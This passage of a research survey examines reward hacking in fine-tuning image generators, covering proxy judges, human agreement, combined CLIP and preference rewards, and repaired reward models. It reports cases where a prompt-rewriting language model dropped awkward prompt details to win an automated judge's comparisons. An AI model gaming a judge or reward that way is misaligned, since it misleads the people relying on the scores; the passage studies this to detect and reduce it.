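In four of the eight cases, training on HPSv3 raised the win rate judged by HPSv3 above 50% but pushed the one judged by Gemini below 50%. One of the four, guidance on FLUX, is weak evidence because the result is close to 50% and the margin of error is about five or six points. The two win rates conflicted most when the language model could reword the prompt for FLUX. The new pictures won 67.5% of comparisons judged by HPSv3 but only 12.5% of those judged by Gemini. When rewording, the language model can easily drop an awkward detail and describe a prettier picture instead, and the researchers saw it ignore small but important details.

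Disagreement between two judges shows that at least one of them is wrong, but not which one. After a language model was trained on Gemini's judgments of FLUX pictures with learned negative prompts, the win rate was 62.3% when judged by Gemini and 35.0% when judged by HPSv3. Taken alone, this gap is a sign that the language model was hacking Gemini, but someone has to look at the pictures to tell whether it was. The study's black-and-white example, described earlier, is easy to settle because the prompt plainly asked for black and white. HPSv3 still scored the colour picture 1.68 higher, which corresponds to a predicted preference of about 84%, ignoring the spread that HPSv3 attaches to each score.

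Thirteen human evaluators preferred the Gemini-trained prompts to the defaults on Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 55.8% of comparisons on ordinary requests and 59.5% on deliberately contradictory ones, with ties counted as half. They did not judge the images from HPSv3 training, so the evidence against HPSv3 comes from Gemini and the researchers' own inspection.

### A "gold" score made of proxies

Another response to unreliable held-out scores is to combine several of them. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, did this to test a repair to the clipping in Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. In those methods the probability ratio ρ tends to fall below 1, so the upper limit rarely stops an excessive update towards a high-scoring image. To measure the damage, they divided each of three scores by the original generator's value and took the average:

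gold score = ⅓ · (HPSv2 / original HPSv2 + ImageReward / original ImageReward + UnifiedReward / original UnifiedReward)

The original generator has a gold score of 1. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with ordinary Flow-GRPO to improve GenEval raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.94 but lowered its gold score to 0.84. Training on text rendering instead lowered the gold score to 0.88. The pictures had visibly deteriorated in both cases, so the drop in gold score correctly indicated a loss of quality.

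The gold score did not detect reward hacking when PickScore was the reward. It rose to 1.16, even though Wang, Liang and colleagues noticed that faces had become nearly identical across random seeds and that bodies had distorted proportions. All three parts of the gold score come from models that judge general image quality, and HPSv2 started from the same network as PickScore. Tests by Hong and colleagues suggest that HPSv2 is also poor at detecting malformed bodies. Averaging the scores of individual images cannot reveal that images from different seeds look alike.

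The name "gold" comes from research on language models, where a gold model supplied the preference labels used to train the proxy, so it was the true reward by construction. The gold score here combines three more proxies in a somewhat arbitrary way. ImageReward contributed about two thirds of the rise in the PickScore run because its original value of 1.06 is small compared with its usual range. The formula would not give meaningful results with a weaker generator. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose original ImageReward was close to zero, picking the best of ten images by CLIPScore would have counted as a 23-fold improvement in ImageReward.

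According to the supplement to the conference version, *GRPO-Guard* (2026), human evaluators compared 100 pairs of pictures on the GenEval and text-rendering tasks and clearly preferred the repaired method to the ordinary one. They did not compare pictures from the PickScore runs, where the gold score most needed checking.

### How far people agree

The natural way to check for reward hacking is to ask people, but they often disagree about which of two pictures is better. Shen and colleagues cite agreement of 65.7% for ImageReward's test set and 59.7% for HPSv2's dataset, but the original papers give different figures. Xu and colleagues report the 65.3% mentioned earlier for ImageReward's annotators, and 71.2% agreement between two of the researchers. Wu and colleagues do report 65.7%, but as HPSv2's accuracy on ImageReward's test set.

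For HPSv2's data, Wu and colleagues report 78.1% agreement between two people, much higher than 59.7%. The 59.7% figure probably comes from Ma and colleagues, who report an "average convergence" of 59.9% for that dataset and 76.5% for their own. They don't define convergence exactly, and it may not be the share of matching choices. For example, if agreement is rescaled so that guessing scores 0% and perfect agreement scores 100%, 78.1% becomes 56%. The two papers may therefore be reporting similar levels of agreement on different scales.

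Agreement between raters also depends on which pictures they compare. In Wu and colleagues' test set, it ranged from 61.6% to 93.1% across pairs of generators and was lowest when the two generators were about equally good. ImageReward's pictures all came from Stable Diffusion, which helps to explain its lower agreement. A test for reward hacking compares two versions of one generator, so its raters will probably agree less than raters comparing a good generator with a bad one.

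Human judgments are still useful when agreement is low, because random disagreement averages out across raters. Suppose that the same share p of people prefers the more popular picture in every pair. Two people then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so agreement of 65.3% implies that p is about 0.78. The majority of five people would then pick the more popular picture 92% of the time, though the true figure would differ because real pairs vary in difficulty. Averaging does not remove a bias that most raters share, whether it comes from their tastes or their instructions.

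Studies give annotators quite different instructions. Wu and colleagues put appearance ahead of the prompt, but told annotators to rely more on the prompt when two pictures looked about equally good. Ma and colleagues told theirs to consider more than the match between text and image. Shen and colleagues had annotators rate aesthetics without reference to the prompt. Xu and colleagues required annotators to rank a less toxic picture above one that followed the prompt more closely. Differences like these may help explain why GLIDE's two guidance methods ranked in opposite orders in two human studies.

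Asking for an overall verdict does not avoid the problem. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025), more than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of pictures on six attributes and then overall. Their overall verdicts correlated strongly with aesthetics and only weakly with whether the requested objects were present. People may care little about missing objects, or most pairs may not have differed much in this respect, since all the pictures came from 14 of the best open generators of the time.

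The same study shows a risk in replacing people with a vision-language model. GPT-4o's overall verdicts correlated with human verdicts at 0.46, slightly below PickScore's 0.50, and its judgments of individual attributes were much less connected with one another than people's. In separate tests, Parthasarathy and colleagues found that such models were particularly poor at recognising distorted human anatomy, which people spot easily. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

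### What a convincing test would report

A convincing test would compare the fine-tuned generator with the original at several points during training, to show whether quality peaked before the reward did. It would include held-out scores that share neither the reward's backbone nor its preference data, and would state the backbone and preference data behind every score. To compare two rewards, such as CLIPScore and PickScore, researchers would use the same generator and training method for both but tune the learning rate separately for each, because a badly tuned run could be mistaken for reward hacking.

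A careful human evaluation for reward hacking would use judges who have no stake in the result and don't know which version of the model made each picture. The judges would answer separate questions about prompt adherence, realism, anatomy and appeal, and the researchers would publish the exact wording of each question and how much the judges agreed on it. The evaluation would also need many comparisons, because with 100 pairs the margin of error on a win rate is about ten percentage points. Reliably detecting a preference of 55 to 45 takes about 800 independent comparisons, and more if the same judges or prompts recur.

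The prompts would include requests for images that the reward model is known to score low, such as a dark scene, a plain face or a grainy black-and-white photograph. Each prompt would also need several random seeds, because raters who see one picture at a time can't notice that the generator keeps drawing the same face.

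## Using similarity and preference rewards together

Training on a preference model can make a generator follow its prompts less closely, while CLIP's similarity score measures little besides how well an image matches the prompt, so an obvious remedy is to add the two rewards together. Xue and colleagues tried this with DanceGRPO on an old generator and a much stronger one.

### HPS with and without CLIP

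| Generator and reward | HPS | CLIP score | PickScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, original | 0.239 | 0.363 | 0.202 | 0.421 |
| trained on HPS | 0.365 | 0.380 | 0.217 | 0.521 |
| trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.335 | 0.395 | 0.215 | 0.522 |
| FLUX.1-dev, original | 0.304 | 0.405 | 0.224 | 0.659 |
| trained on HPS | 0.372 | 0.376 | 0.230 | 0.561 |
| trained on HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.427 | 0.228 | 0.687 |

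Training FLUX on HPS alone raised its HPS score but lowered its CLIP and GenEval scores. Adding CLIP to the reward more than reversed both losses and kept 57% of the HPS gain. The model trained on both rewards scored 2.8 points higher on GenEval than the original FLUX, a difference small enough to doubt, especially because GenEval uses CLIP to identify colours. Its 12.6-point lead over the HPS-only model is much harder to dismiss. A developer who used PickScore as the held-out score would have missed the losses from training on HPS alone, because that model had the highest PickScore.

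On Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuning with HPS as the only reward raised every score in the table. Adding CLIP as a second reward reduced the HPS gain by about a quarter and didn't change the GenEval score.

Xue and colleagues do not explain why the same reward helped one generator follow its prompts and hurt the other, but their results suggest a reason. After training on HPS alone, two very different generators had similar scores, with HPS at 0.365 and 0.372, CLIP scores at 0.380 and 0.376, and GenEval at 0.521 and 0.561. This would happen if HPS pushed every generator towards similar pictures, which match their prompts better than Stable Diffusion 1.4's usual output and worse than FLUX's. A weak generator can raise HPS by drawing a recognisable subject, but a strong one already does that and can mostly improve only colour and finish. HPS does little to stop it from losing details of the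 prompt in the process. Hong and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since HPS training improved their small generator and slightly harmed their large one.

The two runs also differed in their use of classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the effect of the prompt. Xue and colleagues found that guidance made training unstable, so they recommend switching it off for strong generators such as FLUX. For Stable Diffusion, which needs guidance to make reasonable pictures, they trained the predictions with and without the prompt together and made one update per round instead of four. Stable Diffusion may have kept its adherence partly because this training was gentler. But its HPS rose almost twice as much as FLUX's, which is surprising if its training was gentler.

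Wang and colleagues also found the drop on FLUX in a separate experiment. When they trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, HPSv2 alone lowered GenEval from 62.9 to 59.3, while the sum of HPSv2 and CLIP raised it to 64.9. On T2I-CompBench, whose prompts combine several objects, attributes and relations, the score fell from 48.2 to 46.8 with HPSv2 alone and rose to 49.2 with the sum.

The detailed results suggest that adding CLIP to the reward mostly prevented damage and improved the generator's abilities little. On GenEval's counting task, the original FLUX scored 71.6, compared with 62.8 after training on HPSv2 alone and 71.8 after training on the sum of the HPSv2 and CLIP scores. CLIP measures object counts poorly, so it is unlikely to have improved FLUX's counting. It probably kept FLUX's images close to those it already made, in which the counts were more often right. CLIP is also weak at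 matching colours to objects. On the task of giving two objects their own colours, the scores were 42.3, 34.8 and 40.8 in the same order, so the sum recovered most of the loss, and the remaining gap is within the range of chance.

### The "oily" pictures

Xue and colleagues added CLIP to improve the pictures' appearance as well as their adherence to the prompt. For the prompt "A photo of cup", the model trained on HPS alone produced pictures with an unnatural, oily look, while the model trained on both rewards produced more natural ones. CLIP can help with this even though it was not trained directly to judge visual finish. Captions often mention whether a picture is a photograph, a painting or a computer rendering, so CLIP can give a lower score to a "photo" that looks rendered.

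Wang and colleagues found a similar effect on prompts that name a style. On their UniGenBench benchmark, FLUX's score for producing the requested style fell from 83.9 to 75.2 after fine-tuning with HPSv2 alone, but was 84.9 with the sum of HPSv2 and CLIP. If this explanation is right, CLIP should help least when a prompt doesn't mention a medium or style.

Alternatively, the CLIP reward may simply have diluted the HPS reward. FLUX reached an HPS of only 0.343 with the mixture, and a model trained on HPS alone might look just as natural if training stopped at that score. Xue and colleagues do not report that control. Dilution cannot easily explain why the CLIP score and GenEval finished above the original FLUX's, so CLIP probably did improve adherence, but it is less clear whether it contributed to the natural look. Human artists preferred fine-tuned FLUX to the original on a set of 240 prompts,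 but they did not compare the mixture with HPS alone.

### Putting scores on one scale

A developer who combines two rewards has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Suppose a generator makes three images for a prompt. Their CLIP cosine similarities are 0.300, 0.301 and 0.302, so the third is slightly ahead. Their HPSv3 scores, which have a much wider range, are 8, 7 and 6, so the first is well ahead. Three common ways of combining these scores lead to different results.

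| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | 8.300 | 7.301 | 6.302 |
| Sum of standardised advantages | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average calibrated win rate | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

In the raw sum, CLIP has almost no effect, for no better reason than that its numbers are small. Xue and colleagues avoid this by standardising each reward before adding:

A_i = Σ_k (r_i^k − μ^k) / σ^k

Here r_i^k is the score of image i on reward k, and μ^k and σ^k are that reward's mean and standard deviation. Group normalisation gives both rewards the same spread, but it discards the size of the original differences. In the example, CLIP's trivial differences therefore cancel HPSv3's large ones exactly.

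Standardising also doesn't guarantee equal influence once there are three or more rewards, because rewards that correlate with each other have more combined influence on the sum. Suppose two preference models have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and none with CLIP. The sum of the three standardised scores then has a correlation of 0.84 with each preference model and 0.47 with CLIP.

Lee and colleagues use calibrated win rates in their method, CaPO. For each prompt they generate N images with the original generator, 16 in their experiments, and replace the raw score r(x_i, c) of each image with its average predicted chance of beating the others:

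R(x_i, c) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ_{j≠i} σ(r(x_i, c) − r(x_j, c))

where σ is the Bradley-Terry curve. Every reward now runs from 0 to 1 and has the same meaning, and a strong preference still counts for more than a weak one. In the example, HPSv3's choice wins because HPSv3 predicts that 88% of people would choose the first image over the third, while CLIP's difference corresponds to only 55% in the other direction.

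That last figure depends on multiplying CLIP's cosines by 100, the scale it learned from training on captions. Unlike a preference model's scale, a similarity score's scale isn't set by human choices. Doubling CLIP's scale would roughly double its influence in this example. Lee and colleagues faced this problem with two of their three rewards, VQAScore and an aesthetic model called VILA, and had to adjust both to approximate win rates. Calibration also doesn't check whether each model's confidence is justified, so a model that is confidently wrong keeps its full influence.

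CaPO also changes how training pairs are chosen when rewards conflict. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward. CaPO draws its good examples from the images that no other image dominates (the upper Pareto frontier) and its bad examples from a corresponding lower frontier. It then trains the generator so that the change in the two images' relative probability matches the difference in their average win rates. Choosing pairs from the frontiers avoids having to set weights for the rewards at that step, but an image can reach the upper frontier with the highest score on one reward and poor scores on the others. An image that exploits a single reward could therefore still be chosen as a good example, though a low average win rate would limit its effect.

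Lee and colleagues trained SDXL on VQAScore, VILA and the general preference model MPS. The table compares Pareto selection with two alternatives. One picks the images with the highest and lowest sums of calibrated rewards, and the other trains a separate model on each reward and merges the models' weights.

| Method | MPS | VQAScore | VILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SDXL | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 |
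| Sum of calibrated rewards | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 |
| Merged models | 11.44 | 0.835 | 6.259 |
| Pareto selection | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 |

Pareto selection came first on all three scores by small margins, except that the merged model was slightly ahead on MPS for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The comparison did not include a raw sum of the rewards, so it does not show how much calibration contributed. GenEval is a better check because the three scores were also the training rewards. It rose from 0.55 to 0.59 for SDXL and from 0.68 to 0.71 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. At least on these generators, CaPO raised a preference score, an aesthetic score and a measure of prompt adherence together.

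### Equal weights, unequal influence

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) show in *FewStepRL* that an unweighted sum of rewards can be far from balanced. They started from a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and used the unweighted sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore as the reward. Five of their seven training methods compared images within a group generated for the same prompt, and the other two used the reward's gradient.

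CLIPScore was a third of the reward by weight, but it fell in all five group-based runs, from 0.289 to between 0.279 and 0.285 after 400 rounds. Both gradient-based runs raised it, to 0.317 and 0.322.

A group-based method can respond only to differences between images for the same prompt. CLIPScore varied by only about 0.01 among those images, a quarter of its spread across the whole batch. Lin, Ren and colleagues found that, with equal weights, PickScore contributed 53.6% of the variance at the start of training, CLIPScore 30.4% and HPSv2 16.0%.

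These shares depend heavily on the units. The reported PickScores of about 0.86 look like the usual values of about 22 divided by 26, whereas the CLIPScore and HPSv2 figures look like plain cosines. If so, the researchers in effect multiplied PickScore's cosine by almost four, and its variance by about 15. Adding three plain cosines would have given PickScore about 7% of the variance, HPSv2 32% and CLIPScore 61%. The choice of units, which seems unrelated to what people want, could have determined which reward dominated.

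CLIPScore had nearly twice HPSv2's share of the variance, yet HPSv2 rose in all five runs while CLIPScore fell, so variance alone does not explain the outcome. HPSv2 probably rose partly because PickScore tends to give high scores to the same pictures, so training that raised PickScore also raised HPSv2. CLIPScore did not overlap with another reward in this way.

Lin, Ren and colleagues then changed the weights. In the table, the first five rows after the starting point use 24 images per prompt unless stated otherwise, and the group-based rows all use the same training method.

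| Reward | Method | CLIPScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | | 0.289 | 0.297 |
| Equal sum | Group-based | 0.281 | 0.329 |
| CLIPScore weighted 8 to 1 to 1 | Group-based | 0.302 | no gain |
| CLIPScore alone | Group-based | 0.308 | no gain |
| CLIPScore alone, 72 images per prompt | Group-based | 0.325 | no gain |
| Equal sum | Reward gradient (ReFL) | 0.317 | 0.368 |
| HPSv2 alone | Reward gradient (ReFL) | 0.284 to 0.288 | up to 0.395 |

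A group-based method can therefore raise CLIPScore when the other rewards do not outweigh it, and larger groups help. But neither HPSv2 nor PickScore improved in any of the three CLIP-focused runs. In the two runs on CLIPScore alone, a separate aesthetic score fell by 0.64 and 0.98 from a start of 5.36, and the accuracy of text in the pictures fell by 18 to 19 percentage points from about 51%. No final CLIP score is available for Ba and colleagues' collapsed run, but these runs clearly raised the similarity reward while other measures of the pictures got worse, which is the usual warning sign of reward hacking.

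HPSv2 alone left CLIPScore almost unchanged here, although HPS alone had lowered it on FLUX. So a preference reward doesn't always lower image-text similarity, and the effect depends on the generator and the training method.

The gradient-based runs probably avoided the conflict because they didn't depend on sampling an image that was better on all three scores. When a group contains no such image, a group-based method has to trade one score against another, whereas a gradient can still give a change to the pixels that raises all three at once. At least some of the improvement was real, as GenEval 2 rose from 0.363 to 0.463 in one run and 0.452 in the other.

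Combining three rewards did not prevent over-optimization in these runs for long. In the run with the highest reward, an aesthetic score that was not part of the reward peaked at about 6.09 by round 100 and fell to 5.91 by round 400, while the summed reward kept rising from 1.57 to 1.64. HPSv3, which was also not part of the reward, peaked by round 100 too. The final images still scored above the starting point on both measures, so this would be reward hacking only in the looser sense. Each configuration was run only once, so another random seed might change the smaller differences.

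### Adding CLIP to a stronger judge

Adding a CLIP reward helps less when the main reward already measures how well the image matches the prompt. Wang and colleagues added a CLIP reward to Pref-GRPO, in which a vision-language model compares images in pairs.

| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
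| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP | 61.8 | 64.9 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |
| Pref-GRPO and CLIP | 70.0 | 71.3 | 22.86 | 1.41 | 6.44 |

Adding CLIP to HPSv2 raised scores by 3.0 points on UniGenBench and 5.5 on GenEval. Adding it to Pref-GRPO raised them by only 0.6 and 0.7, which could be chance, and all three quality scores in the table fell slightly. Wang and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking in the pictures and suggest that the pairwise comparisons kept the model from exploiting the CLIP reward. That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because CLIP may have had little influence on training. A developer who can run the pairwise judge gets most of the benefit without CLIP.

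### Opposite biases and shared ones

Shen and colleagues, who developed SRPO, object that mixing rewards offsets opposite biases without removing them. A mixture of HPSv2 and PickScore, for instance, would leave each model's colour bias unchanged.

Mixing reward models changes none of their weights, so each model keeps its biases. Those biases matter less if they cancel in the total reward, because the generator responds only to the total. For example, suppose one reward is q + v and the other is q − v, where q is a picture's real quality and v is how vivid it is. Their average is q, so training on it doesn't push the generator to make pictures more or less vivid.

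Real biases are unlikely to cancel exactly. One model's reward for vivid colour may keep growing while the other's penalty levels off, or the two may balance on landscapes but not on portraits. The generator then moves to the point where the two slopes balance, which changes with the weights. Wang and colleagues saw something like this when they summed HPSv2 and CLIP, which reduced over-saturation but did not eliminate it. Hong and colleagues still got over-saturated colours when they combined HPS with an object detector.

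The FLUX results suggest that the objection doesn't fully explain the effect of mixing. If CLIP had only cancelled part of HPS's bias, the mixture's prompt adherence should have fallen between that of the HPS-only model and that of the original model. In both laboratories it was slightly higher than the original model's on GenEval, which suggests that CLIP also supplied information about the prompt that HPS lacked. However, the margins were small, and GenEval's scoring partly overlaps with CLIP's. A better test would be to have people rate a model trained on the mixture, a model trained only on HPS, and a second HPS-only model whose training stopped at the mixture's HPS score.

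Combining rewards cannot correct an error that all of them share, and neither can averaging held-out scores. Suppose the rewards have equal weights, and that quality, each reward's separate error and the shared error are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.25. The table shows how much quality and each type of error contribute, on average, to the scores of images that a developer selects for scoring high.

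| Number of rewards | Quality | Shared error | Separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| 3 | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Very many | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The ensemble is clearly better than a single reward, because more of each gain in score reflects real improvement. But a growing share of the remaining error is common to all the members, and this error doesn't make their scores disagree on the selected images. Training the generator hard makes the problem worse than the table suggests, since the generator can run out of ways to improve quality while the shared error is still easy to increase. Taking the lowest score instead of the average stops exploits that inflate only one member's score, but not those that inflate every member's score, because they raise the lowest score too.

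CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore probably make many of the same errors. All three did worse than random scores on Winoground, so adding them together gives a generator little reliable guidance on who is doing what to whom. A reward that handles word order correctly would add more than a fourth CLIP-based score, provided its scale is large enough to influence the total.

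## Changing the reward model to make it harder to exploit

Adding rewards together does not remove the errors in each one, so several groups have tried to correct the reward itself. Most started from one known fault, such as poor counting or a bias towards glossy pictures. Fixing one fault can leave others in place, and can also create a new way to exploit the reward.

### Comparing the prompt with false ones

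PickScore may give an attractive picture of three dogs a high score even when the prompt asks for two. TextNorm, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2024, also scores the picture against similar but false prompts, such as "three dogs" and "two cats". For an image x, the true prompt c and false prompts c_1 to c_m, the new reward is

exp(r(x, c)/τ) / [ exp(r(x, c)/τ) + Σ_j exp(r(x, c_j)/τ) ].

The temperature τ sets how strongly differences between the scores affect the result. CLIP's training uses the same formula to pick the right caption from a batch, but here there are only a few alternatives, chosen to be hard to rule out.

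Suppose an attractive picture of three dogs scores 22.0 for "two dogs", 22.5 for "three dogs" and 19.0 for "two cats". A plainer picture of two dogs scores 21.0, 20.0 and 18.0 for the same prompts. For "two dogs", the original reward ranks the picture of three dogs higher, but TextNorm with τ = 1 gives it 0.37 and the picture of two dogs 0.71.

A simple rule can supply the false prompts when the prompt is about numbers. For more complicated prompts, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write them, guided by examples of common image-generator mistakes. On TIA2, their benchmark of human labels, PickScore alone had an AUROC of 0.764, where 0.5 is guessing. Random false prompts lowered it to 0.641, while GPT-4's raised it to 0.780. Adding ImageReward, with a penalty when the two models disagreed, raised it to 0.822, a larger improvement than the false prompts gave.

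Kim and colleagues then had people compare generators fine-tuned on 30 prompts. After reward-weighted training on a fixed set of images, the TextNorm version won about twice as many comparisons as its rivals on how well images matched the prompt, and image quality was about the same. After training with DDPO, its lead on matching the prompt was larger, but image quality fell.

Kim and colleagues suspect that the quality fell because they had tuned TextNorm on labels that were mainly about the match. The formula suggests a more basic reason, which is that TextNorm does not reward an image's general appeal. If the original reward is split, as before, into the image's general appeal, a(x), and its match with the prompt, m(x, c), the factor exp(a(x)/τ) appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. Adding 5 points to all of an image's scores would therefore leave its TextNorm reward unchanged.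 This does little harm when the generator trains on images that the original model made, but DDPO keeps producing new ones, and their quality can drift.

TextNorm can also miss any mistake that its false prompts don't cover. If they vary only the number of dogs, a picture of two dogs with the wrong collars gets no extra penalty. Human raters noticed the loss of quality, but the paper reports no test in which the false prompts left out the relevant mistakes.

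### Training on one image and two prompts

Su and colleagues put the false prompts into the reward model's training data instead of its formula. Each of their CrossPairs consists of one image, a correct description c_w and an incorrect one c_l. Training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, but the lead inside it becomes

r(x, c_w) − r(x, c_l) = m(x, c_w) − m(x, c_l).

The appeal term a(x) cancels here too, so the model cannot lower its loss by scoring how good an image looks. But about three quarters of the training examples were ordinary human choices between two images, and the model still learns a(x) from these. Unlike TextNorm, the finished reward therefore depends partly on how good an image looks.

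Su and colleagues built the 37,444 CrossPairs without new annotation. They took existing datasets of images with questions or captions and made the false descriptions by rule, swapping the colours or materials of two objects, reversing a spatial relation such as left and right, or changing a count by one.

The visual tests on which CrossPairs preserved the model's accuracy compare two prompts for one image, as the CrossPairs themselves do, but fine-tuning a generator requires comparing images for the same prompt. On MJ-Bench, where people had labelled which of two generated images matched a prompt better, CrossPairs raised accuracy from 62.4% to 68.0%. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 75.0% on counting and from 61.5% to 68.4% on actions. None of the rules had targeted actions, so the model had learned more than how to spot the specific changes in its training data.

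Su and colleagues report that their reward model improves GenEval results over other reward models by an average of 4.0% in best-of-n selection and 5.5% in reinforcement learning. Its lead over the strongest competitor is smaller. With 50 candidates per prompt, the images it picked passed 64.5% of the time on SD-Turbo and 78.1% on FLUX.1-Schnell, 2.1 and 2.4 points ahead of the next best model, which on FLUX.1-Schnell was plain CLIP.

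Leaving out the CrossPairs made only a small and inconsistent difference to selection among finished pictures, but a large one in reinforcement learning. When Su and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the version without CrossPairs, its GenEval score fell from about 46% at iteration 10 to about 39% at iteration 50. With CrossPairs, it reached 61.5%.

Su and colleagues obtained the 61.5% with classifier-free guidance switched off and only ten denoising steps, which makes the untrained generator's pictures poor. In Wang, Liang and colleagues' experiment, the same generator scored 63% before any training, presumably under more favourable settings. The comparison between the two rewards is still fair, but it doesn't show that CrossPairs would improve the generator as people normally use it.

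CrossPairs don't correct a(x), so a generator could still raise this reward with gloss or vivid colour. Su and colleagues checked for a loss of visual quality with an automatic aesthetic score, which was 6.42 with or without CrossPairs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. That score could easily miss malformed objects. In one of their examples, only the generator trained with CrossPairs drew the requested four stop signs, but some were distorted. The paper reports no human ratings that would show how common such distortions are.

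### Removing the penalty on detail

Ba and colleagues, who argue that similarity scores penalise images for containing more than the prompt mentions, built two rewards to avoid this. The first, the Image-Contained-Text (ICT) score, is meant to measure how much of the prompt an image contains, regardless of what else is in it. They trained CLIP to reproduce labels based on

min( CLIP(x, c)/θ, 1 ),

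where θ is a threshold. If θ were 0.30, an image with a cosine of 0.24 would get a label of 0.8, and images with cosines of 0.30 and 0.36 would both get 1. Above the threshold, a lower cosine no longer costs anything.

In each of Ba and colleagues' image triplets, only the rejected and chosen images get their labels this way. The third, richer image automatically gets a label of 1 for both the short and the expanded prompt, with no required check that it shows what the prompt asked for. Images paired with unrelated prompts get 0, which penalizes the model for ignoring the text.

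The second reward, the High-Preference (HP) score, doesn't use the prompt. It is a CLIP image encoder with a small added network, which Ba and colleagues trained to rank the third image above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one. They also multiplied the two scores to make a combined reward.

Ten annotators compared images that generators trained on each reward had produced for 300 prompts. The ICT version beat the original generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, in 56.2% of comparisons, the HP version in 70.9% and the combined version in 67.3%. The HP version beat a version trained on PickScore in 61.7% of comparisons, and the combined version did so in 71.4%. Yet the HP reward is worse than PickScore at predicting which of two Pick-a-Pic images people chose (65.0% against 74.8%). A reward's accuracy on choices between older images evidently doesn't predict well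 how it will work on a recent generator.

These results give little support to the theory behind ICT. If the main problem were a penalty built into image-text similarity, removing that penalty should have produced most of the gain, but the largest gain over the original generator came from a reward that involves no text. A likelier explanation is that HP learned to recognise the style of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which made the third image in every triplet. The generator in this experiment is a faster version of that model, so training on HP may have taught it to imitate the slower model.

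The most obvious way to exploit the reward is to add the same ornate finish to every picture. Ba and colleagues found that the ICT version kept pictures simple when prompts asked for simple shapes, but they report only example pictures. Their measure of detail, based on how much a picture can be compressed as a JPEG, rose from 313 to 335 with HP, though random speckle would raise it too. They report GenEval results for ICT and for the combination, but not for HP alone, where the risk of ignoring the prompt would be greatest.

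### Subtracting an unwanted look

SRPO, which did well in Shen and colleagues' human study, keeps an existing reward model but changes how training uses it. It scores each image twice, once with a phrase for a wanted quality, such as "Realistic photo", in front of the prompt, and once with a phrase for an unwanted quality, such as "CG Render". The reward is the first score minus the second.

To see what this removes, write the score for an image x, a phrase w and a prompt c as

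r(x, w, c) = a(x) + m(x, c) + s(x, w) + e(x, w, c).

The new terms are s, the match between image and phrase, and e, any effect that depends on the phrase and the prompt together. With w₊ as the wanted phrase and w₋ as the unwanted one, subtraction leaves

s(x, w₊) − s(x, w₋) + e(x, w₊, c) − e(x, w₋, c).

If HPSv2.1 favours reddish pictures whatever the text, that bias is part of a(x) and disappears, but so does m(x, c), the match with the prompt.

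The same thing happens with vectors. Suppose the three components of each vector represent subject, redness and realism, and the text vectors are (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) with the wanted phrase and (0.6, 0.3, −0.3) with the unwanted one. Their difference is (0, 0, 0.8), so the reward is 0.8 times the image's realism component, regardless of the image's subject or redness.

Shen and colleagues also give a version that keeps some of what subtraction removes:

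(1 − k) · r(x, w₋, c) + k · r(x, w₊, c) = r(x, w₋, c) + k · [ r(x, w₊, c) − r(x, w₋, c) ].

This restores the match with the prompt, but it also restores the general bias with the same weight. A larger k makes both less important relative to the wanted quality, so no value of k keeps the match while removing the bias.

In practice, Shen and colleagues usually calculate the two scores at different noise levels, so the shared terms cancel only approximately. Training also took only about ten minutes on 32 graphics cards, which may be why the generator still followed its prompts and its GenEval score fell only slightly.

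The reward still includes everything the model associates with one phrase more than the other. If HPSv2.1 associates "realistic photo" with attractive faces, for example, SRPO will reward them. The method also fails when the model barely recognises the phrase. Shen and colleagues found that training towards "Cyberpunk", a rare word in HPSv2's data, produced grid-like artifacts, and people rated most of the results about the same as the original generator's. Common words such as "painting" worked best.

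Shen and colleagues looked at the generated images and report seeing no reward hacking with CLIP, PickScore or HPSv2.1 as the underlying model, although CLIP brought less improvement. Their human study favoured realism, so it could easily have missed images that were too realistic, such as a requested cartoon that looks like a photograph.

### Looking for malformed objects

None of these repairs deals directly with extra limbs or warped rackets. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward for that purpose without training any network. They ask the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts and use the probabilities of its two possible answers:

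ArtifactReward(x) = P("no") / [ P("yes") + P("no") ].

They tuned only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images. A language model examined the cases misjudged under the current wording and proposed new versions, and the best ones went on to the next round. One resulting version mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

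On the 202 pairs of well-formed and malformed pictures described earlier, ArtifactReward was right 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the best existing reward model. If any of those pictures were also used to tune the question, the 80% somewhat overstates its accuracy.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to their earlier training runs on Janus-Pro. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings on the WISE benchmark.

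| Reward | 1B, realism | 1B, aesthetics | 7B, realism | 7B, aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
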